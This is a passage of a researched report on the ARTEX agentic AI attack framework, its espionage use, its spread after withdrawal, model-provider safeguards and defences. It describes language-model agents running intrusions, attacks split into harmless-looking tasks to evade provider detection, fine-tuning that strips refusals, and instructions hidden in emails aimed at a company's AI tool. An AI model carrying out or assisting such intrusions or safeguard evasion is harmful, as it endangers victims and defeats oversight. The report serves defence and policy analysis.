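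CrowdStrike's October report came out more than three weeks before any of the breaches became public, so it could not have covered them. The American targets in published accounts of the report are companies and think tanks, not federal agencies. This is only slight evidence against a connection between Vapor Panda and the breaches, because CrowdStrike has not published most of its list of targets and Vapor Panda was still attacking new ones at the end of October.

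The group remains a reasonable suspect, along with Storm-0940, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. All four are Chinese groups that have used ARTEX. To narrow the list, investigators would need more distinctive evidence, such as the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor on one of the agencies' machines. CrowdStrike and SpyCloud could also compare Vapor Panda's controller with the rented server, but neither has said publicly whether the two are related.

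## Attempts to restrict the tool and the language models behind it

Vapor Panda relied on others for its framework, ARTEX, and its language models. In principle, the developer of ARTEX could have withheld the code, or the companies behind the models could have refused Vapor Panda's requests. The developer had withdrawn ARTEX nine days before the campaign began.

### The developer's statement

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike described the South Korean thefts, ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, posted a statement on GitHub. The developer denied any link to the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" (Cox, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, 2026). The developer also described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorized testing (YAC News, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says*, 2026). The statement ended with an announcement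 that the project would get no more updates and would become closed source.

The stated purpose is plausible. The same account publishes ScopeSentry, which scans an organization's systems and has more than 2,000 stars. The FBI blames the attacks on "a variety of malicious cyber actors" and does not accuse the developer of taking part.

But the developer had no practical way to limit ARTEX to authorized testing. According to YAC News, the code came out on 26 July under the AGPL-3.0 license, which lets anyone copy, change, pass on or sell a program, provided that they share the source code of their version. The developer can't restrict what people use the program for, or revoke the license from anyone who follows its terms. Using ARTEX for attacks didn't violate the license, although it was illegal under computer crime laws.

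It is also unclear whether the developer deleted the code or only hid it, because GitHub shows the same "not found" page in both cases. People who already had ARTEX could keep using it either way, because their copies ran on their own servers. Vapor Panda could have downloaded the original before 8 October or one of the copies afterward.

### Copies, a paid edition and a hidden backdoor

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub on the day the original disappeared. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The FBI estimated that the original had about a tenth as many stars. The maintainer of another copy promises to keep updating it, so the end of official development may have made little difference to users. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184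 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 families, some with new names such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver.

Several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. Cox (2026) asked them about requests to take it down, and the article's headline, *I'm not going to remove the repository*, is evidently one distributor's answer.

Microsoft was investigating attacks made with ARTEX while GitHub, which it owns, hosted copies of the tool. In March 2021, GitHub took down a researcher's working demonstration of ProxyLogon, the attack on Exchange servers that Vapor Panda was using at the time. Many security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft also makes Exchange. GitHub then rewrote its rules to allow tools with both defensive and offensive uses, but kept the right to restrict them in rare cases of widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver malware.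 ARTEX doesn't clearly fall under that exception, because it runs on the attacker's server and victims don't download it.

The FBI also mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, but doesn't name the seller. The developer's plan to make ARTEX closed source might suggest that the developer sells it, but the developer also promised no further updates, which suggests otherwise. The Hacker News lists "ARTEX-Pro" among the renamed forks. If that is the same product, anyone could be selling it.

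The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warned on 6 November that a ready-to-run ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, contained a hidden backdoor. YAC News reports that people had downloaded the package about 9,000 times and that 62 ARTEX installations on the open internet were running it in early November. Those 62 were about 4% of the exposed consoles that researchers counted in the same week. The association found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

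If someone did use it, they could have read whatever an ARTEX user had stolen, or launched attacks from that user's server. Investigators who trace an attack to a server running the tampered copy therefore have to consider that a third party may have controlled it. A legitimate tester who installed that copy would have put clients' data at risk.

### How far ARTEX spread after the withdrawal

The best measurement comes from the security company Intezer, as reported by The Hacker News. The console of every ARTEX version, including the translation and the renamed forks, shows the same icon in the browser tab. Intezer searched for that icon in internet scans from 1 June to 24 November and found 8,427 exposed consoles. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal.

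Other researchers counted the consoles that were online at one time:

| Source | Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 5 November | 1,465 | Exposed ARTEX consoles |
| Check Point | 5 November | 1,608 | Exposed ARTEX consoles that were live |
| Shadowserver | 23 November | About 4,200 | Exposed installations of 15 AI attack frameworks |
| Intezer | Week to 24 November | About 4,200 | Exposed ARTEX consoles |

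The FBI's figure of "over 1,600" is probably Check Point's, although Greig credits it to Censys, whose own summary gives the lower number.

The two figures of 4,200 match only by coincidence. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, included ARTEX's competitors in its count. According to Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), ARTEX made up around 70% of that count on most days, which would be somewhat under 3,000 installations. Intezer's number is higher partly because it covers a whole week, and many consoles are online for only a few days.

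ARTEX spread much faster after its developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but it was already spreading quickly. Intezer found fewer than ten new consoles a week in August, yet 831 had appeared by the time of the withdrawal. At least 750 of them must therefore have appeared after the start of September, an average of more than 140 a week and at least fourteen times the August rate. After the withdrawal, between 900 and 1,300 new consoles appeared each week. The Hacker News writes that the withdrawal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened", but some of the later growth would probably have happened anyway.

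ARTEX also received a lot of publicity in those weeks. On 20 November, when the breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department became public, people forked the English translation about once every two minutes. Many of them had probably only just heard of the tool.

The withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but its effect on demand can't be determined from the count alone. It might have increased demand by making ARTEX look forbidden, or reduced the numbers because some people would have found the original page empty and given up. To find out, researchers would need to compare ARTEX with a similar tool that got the same attention and stayed online.

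### Why consoles are not a count of attackers

*ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reported Censys's finding that ARTEX use could extend far beyond the known attacks. It probably does, but many of the ARTEX consoles belong to testers, researchers or people who tried the tool once.

Intezer counted internet addresses, so it counted a console again whenever its owner moved it to a new server. The median console was reachable for eight days. Intezer would have counted an attacker who moved every eight days about six times between the withdrawal and 24 November. Other users probably installed ARTEX, tried it for a week and switched it off. Only 1,458 of the consoles stayed online for 30 days or more.

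Shadowserver's honeypots, which are decoy machines, provide some evidence of what the exposed installations were doing. Between 9 and 23 November, the honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses running AI attack frameworks. That is a small fraction of the thousands of installations online, but the fraction that attacked anyone could be larger, because an attacker with a list of foreign ministries might never contact a honeypot, and many attackers route their traffic through other machines.

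The count also misses consoles behind firewalls, and it says little about harm, since Vapor Panda needed only one controller for its whole campaign.

### What a model provider can see

A company that hosts a language model can notice an attack more easily than GitHub can, because it receives the output of the agent's tools, which often includes files and account names from the victim's network. If Vapor Panda used hosted models, all 1.4 billion tokens from a single intrusion passed through some company's servers.

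A company that runs a language model can scan requests for signs of an attack, close accounts, warn victims and train the model to refuse to help with attacks. Anthropic took several of these steps against GTG-1002, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded. OpenAI has also closed accounts it linked to hackers, including, in 2025, a group of Chinese-language accounts that were using ChatGPT for phishing messages and routine hacking tasks.

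Like GTG-1002's framework, ARTEX makes detection harder by splitting an attack into tasks that can look harmless on their own. If Vapor Panda used one of its two models to plan and the other to carry out tasks, the second model's provider would have had much less evidence of an attack.

The provider may also be wrong about who the customer is. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups had used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen accounts to pay for the search for more credentials. Closing such an account also cuts off the victim, and the attackers can continue with another stolen key.

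Attackers who claim to be authorized testers make much the same requests as real testers, so even a provider that reads every request correctly has to decide whether the work is legal. If 1,000 customers use a model for penetration testing and 20 of them are attackers, a filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest testers would stop 18 attackers and 49 testers. The blocked testers would complain or move to a competitor with a weaker filter.

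AI companies can check the customer instead of the request. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller use of its models after they verify their identity. This makes it harder for an anonymous attacker to pose as a tester. Verification doesn't show that a network's owner has agreed to a test, and attackers could steal a verified account.

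### DeepSeek's safeguards

The FBI said only that DeepSeek's Flash models lack "observable" guardrails. Researchers looking at an attacker's console can see that the model answered, but not whether DeepSeek later flagged the account.

Earlier tests also found weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with overtly malicious requests, using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test. The gap is too large to dismiss just because the US government regards DeepSeek as a competitor. However, the requests covered many kinds of harm, and ARTEX users now prefer newer models.

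In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek described R1's built-in safety as moderate and said that safety improved when it added a separate system that screens conversations for risky content. People who download the model don't get this screening, which works only on services that run it.

How much DeepSeek could have done about Vapor Panda therefore depends on how the group accessed the model. If the group used an ordinary DeepSeek account, the company would have had a record of its requests and could have closed the account. If it went through a reseller, DeepSeek might have known only the reseller. If it ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek would have had no record of the requests.

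China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to report and act against customers who use the services for illegal activity. The authorities seem very unlikely to press DeepSeek to apply those rules to a group whose targets match Beijing's interests. The second commercial provider might have been more willing to act, but CrowdStrike couldn't identify the model.

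### Should people publish attack tools?

Supporters of publishing tools like ARTEX argue that defenders need them more than attackers do. A forty-person accounting firm can't easily pay for regular penetration tests, but its IT contractor could run a free tool and find a forgotten client portal before an intruder does. Skilled attackers can build their own software, as GTG-1002 did, so keeping such tools private would mostly hurt defenders. Public code also helps investigators. Intezer could count ARTEX consoles only because they all show the same icon.

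Critics reply that defenders benefit only if they run the tool and then fix what it finds, which can take months, while attackers can use it the same day. In this case attackers began within weeks of the release, and the apparent amateur in South Korea might never have built anything comparable. Vapor Panda, an experienced espionage group, also chose the free tool, which weakens the claim that skilled groups don't need public tools.

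I find the critics more persuasive on ARTEX specifically, because the harm is well documented and nobody has published comparable evidence of how much it helped defenders. That evidence would be hard to collect, since break-ins prevented by testing leave no record.

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In 2020 Paul Litvak, then a researcher at Intezer, studied attackers' use of 129 open-source hacking tools and found that attackers tended to avoid those that were complicated to use. Litvak suggested that developers make their tools harder to misuse, or at least add unusual values that defenders can search for. ARTEX goes against the first suggestion, because its main attraction is that it's easy to use. Its icon happens to give defenders something to search for, but anyone who edits a copy can remove it.

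Selling a tool only to approved customers can also help, if the seller keeps pursuing stolen copies. Cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, were popular with criminals for years. From 2023 its owner, Fortra, worked with Microsoft and later with police to take down servers running those versions. In 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies it saw had fallen by 80% in two years. But Fortra could use copyright law against people who copied its program without permission, whereas ARTEX's developer had given everyone permission to copy it.

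### Models that no provider can switch off

A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the company's knowledge.

Published weights let penetration testers run a model on their own machines and keep their clients' data private. A hospital, for example, may not want a tester to send a list of its unpatched weaknesses to an outside company, especially one abroad, because the list would be valuable to an attacker. Published weights also let independent researchers examine a model, and they prevent a few companies from deciding who may use the technology. In July 2024 a US government review concluded that there wasn't enough evidence of added danger to justify restricting published weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

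That review predates all the agent-run attacks described here. The case against publishing weights is that it can't be undone. A provider that discovers an attack being run through its service can quickly close the account, but the publisher of a downloaded model can't see the attack or stop it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because users can retrain it to comply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

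Supporters of open weights answer that the best models need expensive hardware, so most attackers will rent access from a provider anyway. This seems right for the South Korean attacker but is much less reassuring about espionage groups. The 1.4 billion tokens average about 1,500 a second over the full 11 days. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers processed an average of about 73,700 input tokens a second, roughly 50 times as many. A group running its own server would process fewer, because DeepSeek's figure comes from a large, carefully tuned system and includes repeated text. Even so, a few such servers could probably have handled the planning for many intrusions at once, and a state-backed group could afford them.

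Restricting future releases would not affect the models people have already downloaded. It would also need China's cooperation, because an American rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights in China.

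## How such attacks are detected and stopped

Nobody can withdraw ARTEX or the models that people have already downloaded, so stopping these attacks is mostly up to the targets. In several published cases, ordinary defenses blocked the agents or limited the damage, while in others the agents succeeded because an ordinary precaution was missing. Companies and agencies chose which cases to describe, so these cases can't be used to calculate a success rate for any defense.

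### Why fast agents make noise

An agent makes quick progress by trying many things, and most attempts leave a record on the victim's systems. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, ARTEX users sent more than 500 requests to look for hidden folders on websites. They also tested what stolen cloud credentials allowed them to do, taking less than a second per check. The attackers who targeted the Dutch institute sent more than 450,000 requests. Few employees generate this kind of activity, so defenders can set alarms to detect it.

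An alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time, and the FBI is concerned that the attackers may finish before defenders can coordinate a response. Joe Lin, whose company makes offensive tools, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that attackers lose stealth and depth by moving this fast, as Constantin reports.

The loss of stealth is better supported by evidence than the loss of depth. At one pharmaceutical company, Vapor Panda's agents recovered an enterprise administrator's account, which is about as deep as an intruder can get in a company's Windows network. Lin also has a commercial reason to play down free tools.

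Attackers have so far chosen to run ARTEX in a way that makes it easier to notice, but they could slow it down and still attack many organizations at once. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says a person typically sends at most 40 commands an hour. If agents kept to that rate against each of 200 targets, they would still send 8,000 commands an hour in total, but each victim would see the pace of a human intruder.

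### What blocked the agents and what let them through

The FBI's alert contains one of the clearest defensive successes. Intruders using ARTEX tried to reach directory servers by four well-known methods, including reusing stolen login data without knowing the password, and endpoint protection blocked the attempts. The alert gives this only a line in a table and doesn't specify the victims, the security product, or whether the agents then found another route.

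Vapor Panda's operator gave an order to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. This is indirect evidence that sensors work, since the order would have been pointless if the sensor were easy to evade.

Partial coverage fails because an intruder can choose a machine without a sensor. If a company has sensors on 95% of its 1,000 machines, 50 have none, and agents can list them quickly.

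The forged login token in the Greek case worked because the mail server still accepted keys from 2022. A token signed with a valid key looks genuine to the server. An alarm for failed logins would have missed the attack, but an alarm for an account suddenly reading many mailboxes might have caught it.

The agent that Wiz linked to Storm-0940 quickly got around blocked addresses and limits on login attempts. Most of its attempts on software vendors still failed, but it is unclear how many failed because of the vendors' defenses and how many because the guessed passwords were wrong.

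### How each measure breaks the chain

Agents make a neglected system more dangerous because they can try every route in. Suppose a forty-person accounting firm has ten possible routes in, each with an independent 10% chance of working. A person with time to try two would have a 19% chance of getting in. Agents that tried all ten would have a 65% chance, which would fall to 27% if the firm closed seven. Real weaknesses aren't independent, but the example shows why closing routes matters more against an attacker who tries them all.

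If the firm takes its forgotten client portal off the internet, attackers can no longer reach the login page or any software flaw behind it. Unlike patching, this works even against flaws that nobody has reported yet. Patching is still worthwhile for systems that must stay online because, according to Constantin, ARTEX typically tries known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. The firm has to know that the portal exists before it can take it offline, which is why the FBI's advice begins with an inventory.

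Phishing-resistant login replaces the password with a passkey or a hardware key. The device proves that it holds a secret without sending it, and it responds only to the genuine website. Password spraying fails because there is no password to guess, and a fake login page collects nothing useful. The protection fails if an old mail service still accepts a password alone, because the agent will eventually try that service. Phishing-resistant login also would not have stopped the attack in Greece, where the agent used a forged token and never had to log in.

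Organizations can limit the harm from leaked credentials by making them expire quickly. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that attackers used Artex to search code for credentials and then used stolen ones against downstream customers. A key that expires the day after a programmer accidentally publishes it is useless to someone who finds it a month later.

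Short-lived tokens help much less against an agent that is already inside. An agent that steals a one-hour token halfway through its life can still use it for 30 minutes, enough time for 750 commands at the rate Meyers gives for ARTEX. Short-lived tokens also don't help if the attacker has the key that signs them, because the attacker can then issue new ones. KIberblick reports that CrowdStrike therefore recommends replacing signing keys after any possible leak, including keys that survive in old backups and exports.

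Narrow cloud permissions limit what an intruder can do after getting in. The role at the pharmaceutical company had permissions broad enough to command thousands of servers. CrowdStrike also recommends a newer version of the internal service that issues temporary cloud credentials. The newer version requires an extra step that an attacker usually can't complete by tricking a server into passing on a request.

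Sensors on internal servers can stop an intruder who has entered through an unprotected machine. Trent points out that organizations often leave sensors off appliances, build systems and old Linux servers because these don't face the internet, and that agents looking for uncovered machines will end up on them. Some appliances can't run a sensor, so the organization has to restrict which machines can reach them, as the Dutch institute did with its segmented network.

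Responders can act faster after an alarm if they already have authority to isolate systems. If the accounting firm's IT contractor sees an intruder on the file server at two in the morning during tax season, the contractor may not dare to disconnect the server without asking a partner. A written agreement would let the contractor disconnect it first and call the partner afterward.

### How the official and commercial advice compares

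The most useful part of the FBI's November alert is its list of what ARTEX users did at each stage. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) came out next. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December and extended the November advice to other AI attack tools. The table compares the December notice and CISA's alert with CrowdStrike's recommendations, as KIberblick and Trent report them.

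| Aim | CrowdStrike | FBI, 5 December | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer ways in | Patch internet-facing systems, especially old Linux servers | List everything exposed and restrict administrators' pages | Take systems off the internet where possible and patch the riskiest flaws first |
| Safer logins | Reject unsigned login statements | Switch off password-only publishing where nobody needs it | Use phishing-resistant login and remove older methods |
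| Less useful credentials | Replace long-lived keys and narrow cloud roles | Use short-lived tokens that cover one task | Give every account the fewest permissions it needs |
| Detection | Put sensors on all machines and search for traces of ARTEX | Look for bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds and the word "artex" | Look for bursts, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic |
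| Response | None reported | Revoke credentials and isolate systems automatically | Rehearse response plans and name people who can take tested steps approved in advance |

CrowdStrike, the FBI and CISA largely agree, but not fully independently. The FBI drew on published company research in November, and CISA refers readers to the FBI's alert. But CISA has also responded to numerous incidents itself, so its conclusion that attackers are using the same techniques as before is stronger evidence than a summary of CrowdStrike's report would be.

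The FBI's most distinctive advice is to prioritize weaknesses by what an attacker could reach through them. Security scanners usually rank flaws by general severity. But an agent can combine several minor flaws, so a minor flaw that helps it reach the tax records may deserve attention before a serious one on a machine that gives no access to other systems.

CISA asks organizations to rehearse their response plans, practice preserving evidence and decide in advance who may act. The FBI goes further by recommending automatic containment. It also wants a person to approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). That advice addresses a different danger, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or invoice that a company's own AI tool reads. The two recommendations are consistent because staff can reconnect a server in minutes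 but may never recover a payment to a thief.

### Why some clues stop working

Defenders can easily search for the word "artex", which the FBI found in file names and in user agents, the labels that programs send to identify themselves to a website. CrowdStrike also lists a folder name and a prefix for cloud roles. Anyone who edits the code can change all of these markers, and renamed versions of ARTEX were already circulating in November. The FBI also warns that attackers may change the user agent after their first look at a target.

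The December notice lists 102 IP addresses, which may become outdated even faster. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December. The FBI therefore advises organizations to check an address against other evidence before blocking it.

These clues are better for finding old break-ins than for preventing new ones. An attacker can rename the tool before the next attack but can't change existing records if the victim keeps them on a separate, protected system, as CISA recommends. A match is a good reason to investigate, although a hired tester may have caused it, and finding no match is only weak evidence that there was no break-in.

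An agent's behavior is harder to disguise because it follows from how agents work. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials as signs of an agent. An attacker can hide these signs by adding delays, but then loses the speed that made the agents attractive. A company's own scanners and coding agents may also send bursts of requests, so a combination of signs is more useful than any single one. For example, there is little legitimate reason for a backup program's account to log in from a new address, read the staff directory and create two accounts within a minute.

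Trent suggests looking for heavy use of language models, citing the 1.4 billion tokens used in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions. This would rarely work for a victim, because the requests go out from the attacker's own server. It would be useful to the company hosting the model, or to an organization whose AI account the attacker had stolen. Trent also mentions attacks on many organizations at once, a pattern that a single victim can't see but CrowdStrike or Microsoft can, because each watches many customers.

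### Whether people can respond in time

Meyers told Kapko that only the speed and scale of these attacks are new. CISA agrees that the techniques are not new, as does Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the agents use common, off-the-shelf tools. The two previously unknown flaws in the Dutch case are a partial exception, because no patch existed for either.

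Familiar techniques can still create a new risk for organizations that attackers used to ignore. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents can now examine a small organization's old subdomains, custom software and archived versions of its website. Roth therefore recommends "defensive minimalism", which means leaving reachable only what people need for their work (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

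Roth also notes that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to take a live system offline takes an hour. That would have been too long at the Dutch institute, where the intruders gained full control of a server in about 12 minutes. It might be fast enough in an intrusion that takes nearly three hours, if the alert comes early. In the attacks on educational institutions that Kaspersky described, the intruders were inside for more than two weeks before they compromised the domain administrators' accounts, so the main problem there was not slow decisions.

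Meyers is right that organizations already know how to block most of these techniques, and prevention doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly. The worry that people react too slowly is justified once an agent has broken in. The use of old techniques is also only limited reassurance. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organization, and attackers can connect ARTEX to a better model when one becomes available.

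Automatic containment would remove the hour's delay, but it can also cause damage. A false alarm could disconnect a hospital's records system, and an attacker who learned what triggers the response could use it to lock out the staff. The risk is smaller if the automatic step is narrow, such as cancelling one token or isolating one laptop, and a person decides whether to disconnect systems that everyone depends on.

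The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders also can't simply copy the attackers' methods. One likely reason is that a defender's agent can do serious harm with one wrong decision, while an attacker loses little if an agent fails at a hundred targets.

Security companies' figures about their own services need careful reading. CrowdStrike (2024) reported an average detection time of four minutes in a test run by MITRE, an American non-profit. The test covered managed services, in which a security company's staff watch a customer's systems, and it measured only detection. It therefore doesn't show how quickly anyone would have stopped the attack, or how well an automatic defense would do against ARTEX. A useful trial would measure the time from first intrusion to containment and count how often the system disconnected something harmless.

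CrowdStrike published several posts about its own products the day after its Vapor Panda report, and six days after the report it announced a service to "Counter AI-Enabled Adversaries". Microsoft also sells security software. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent tests before buying automated protection based on the companies' findings, although they don't make the findings false. The advice to replace old keys, remove forgotten systems and narrow permissions needs less independent testing, because an organization can follow most of it with the software it already has.
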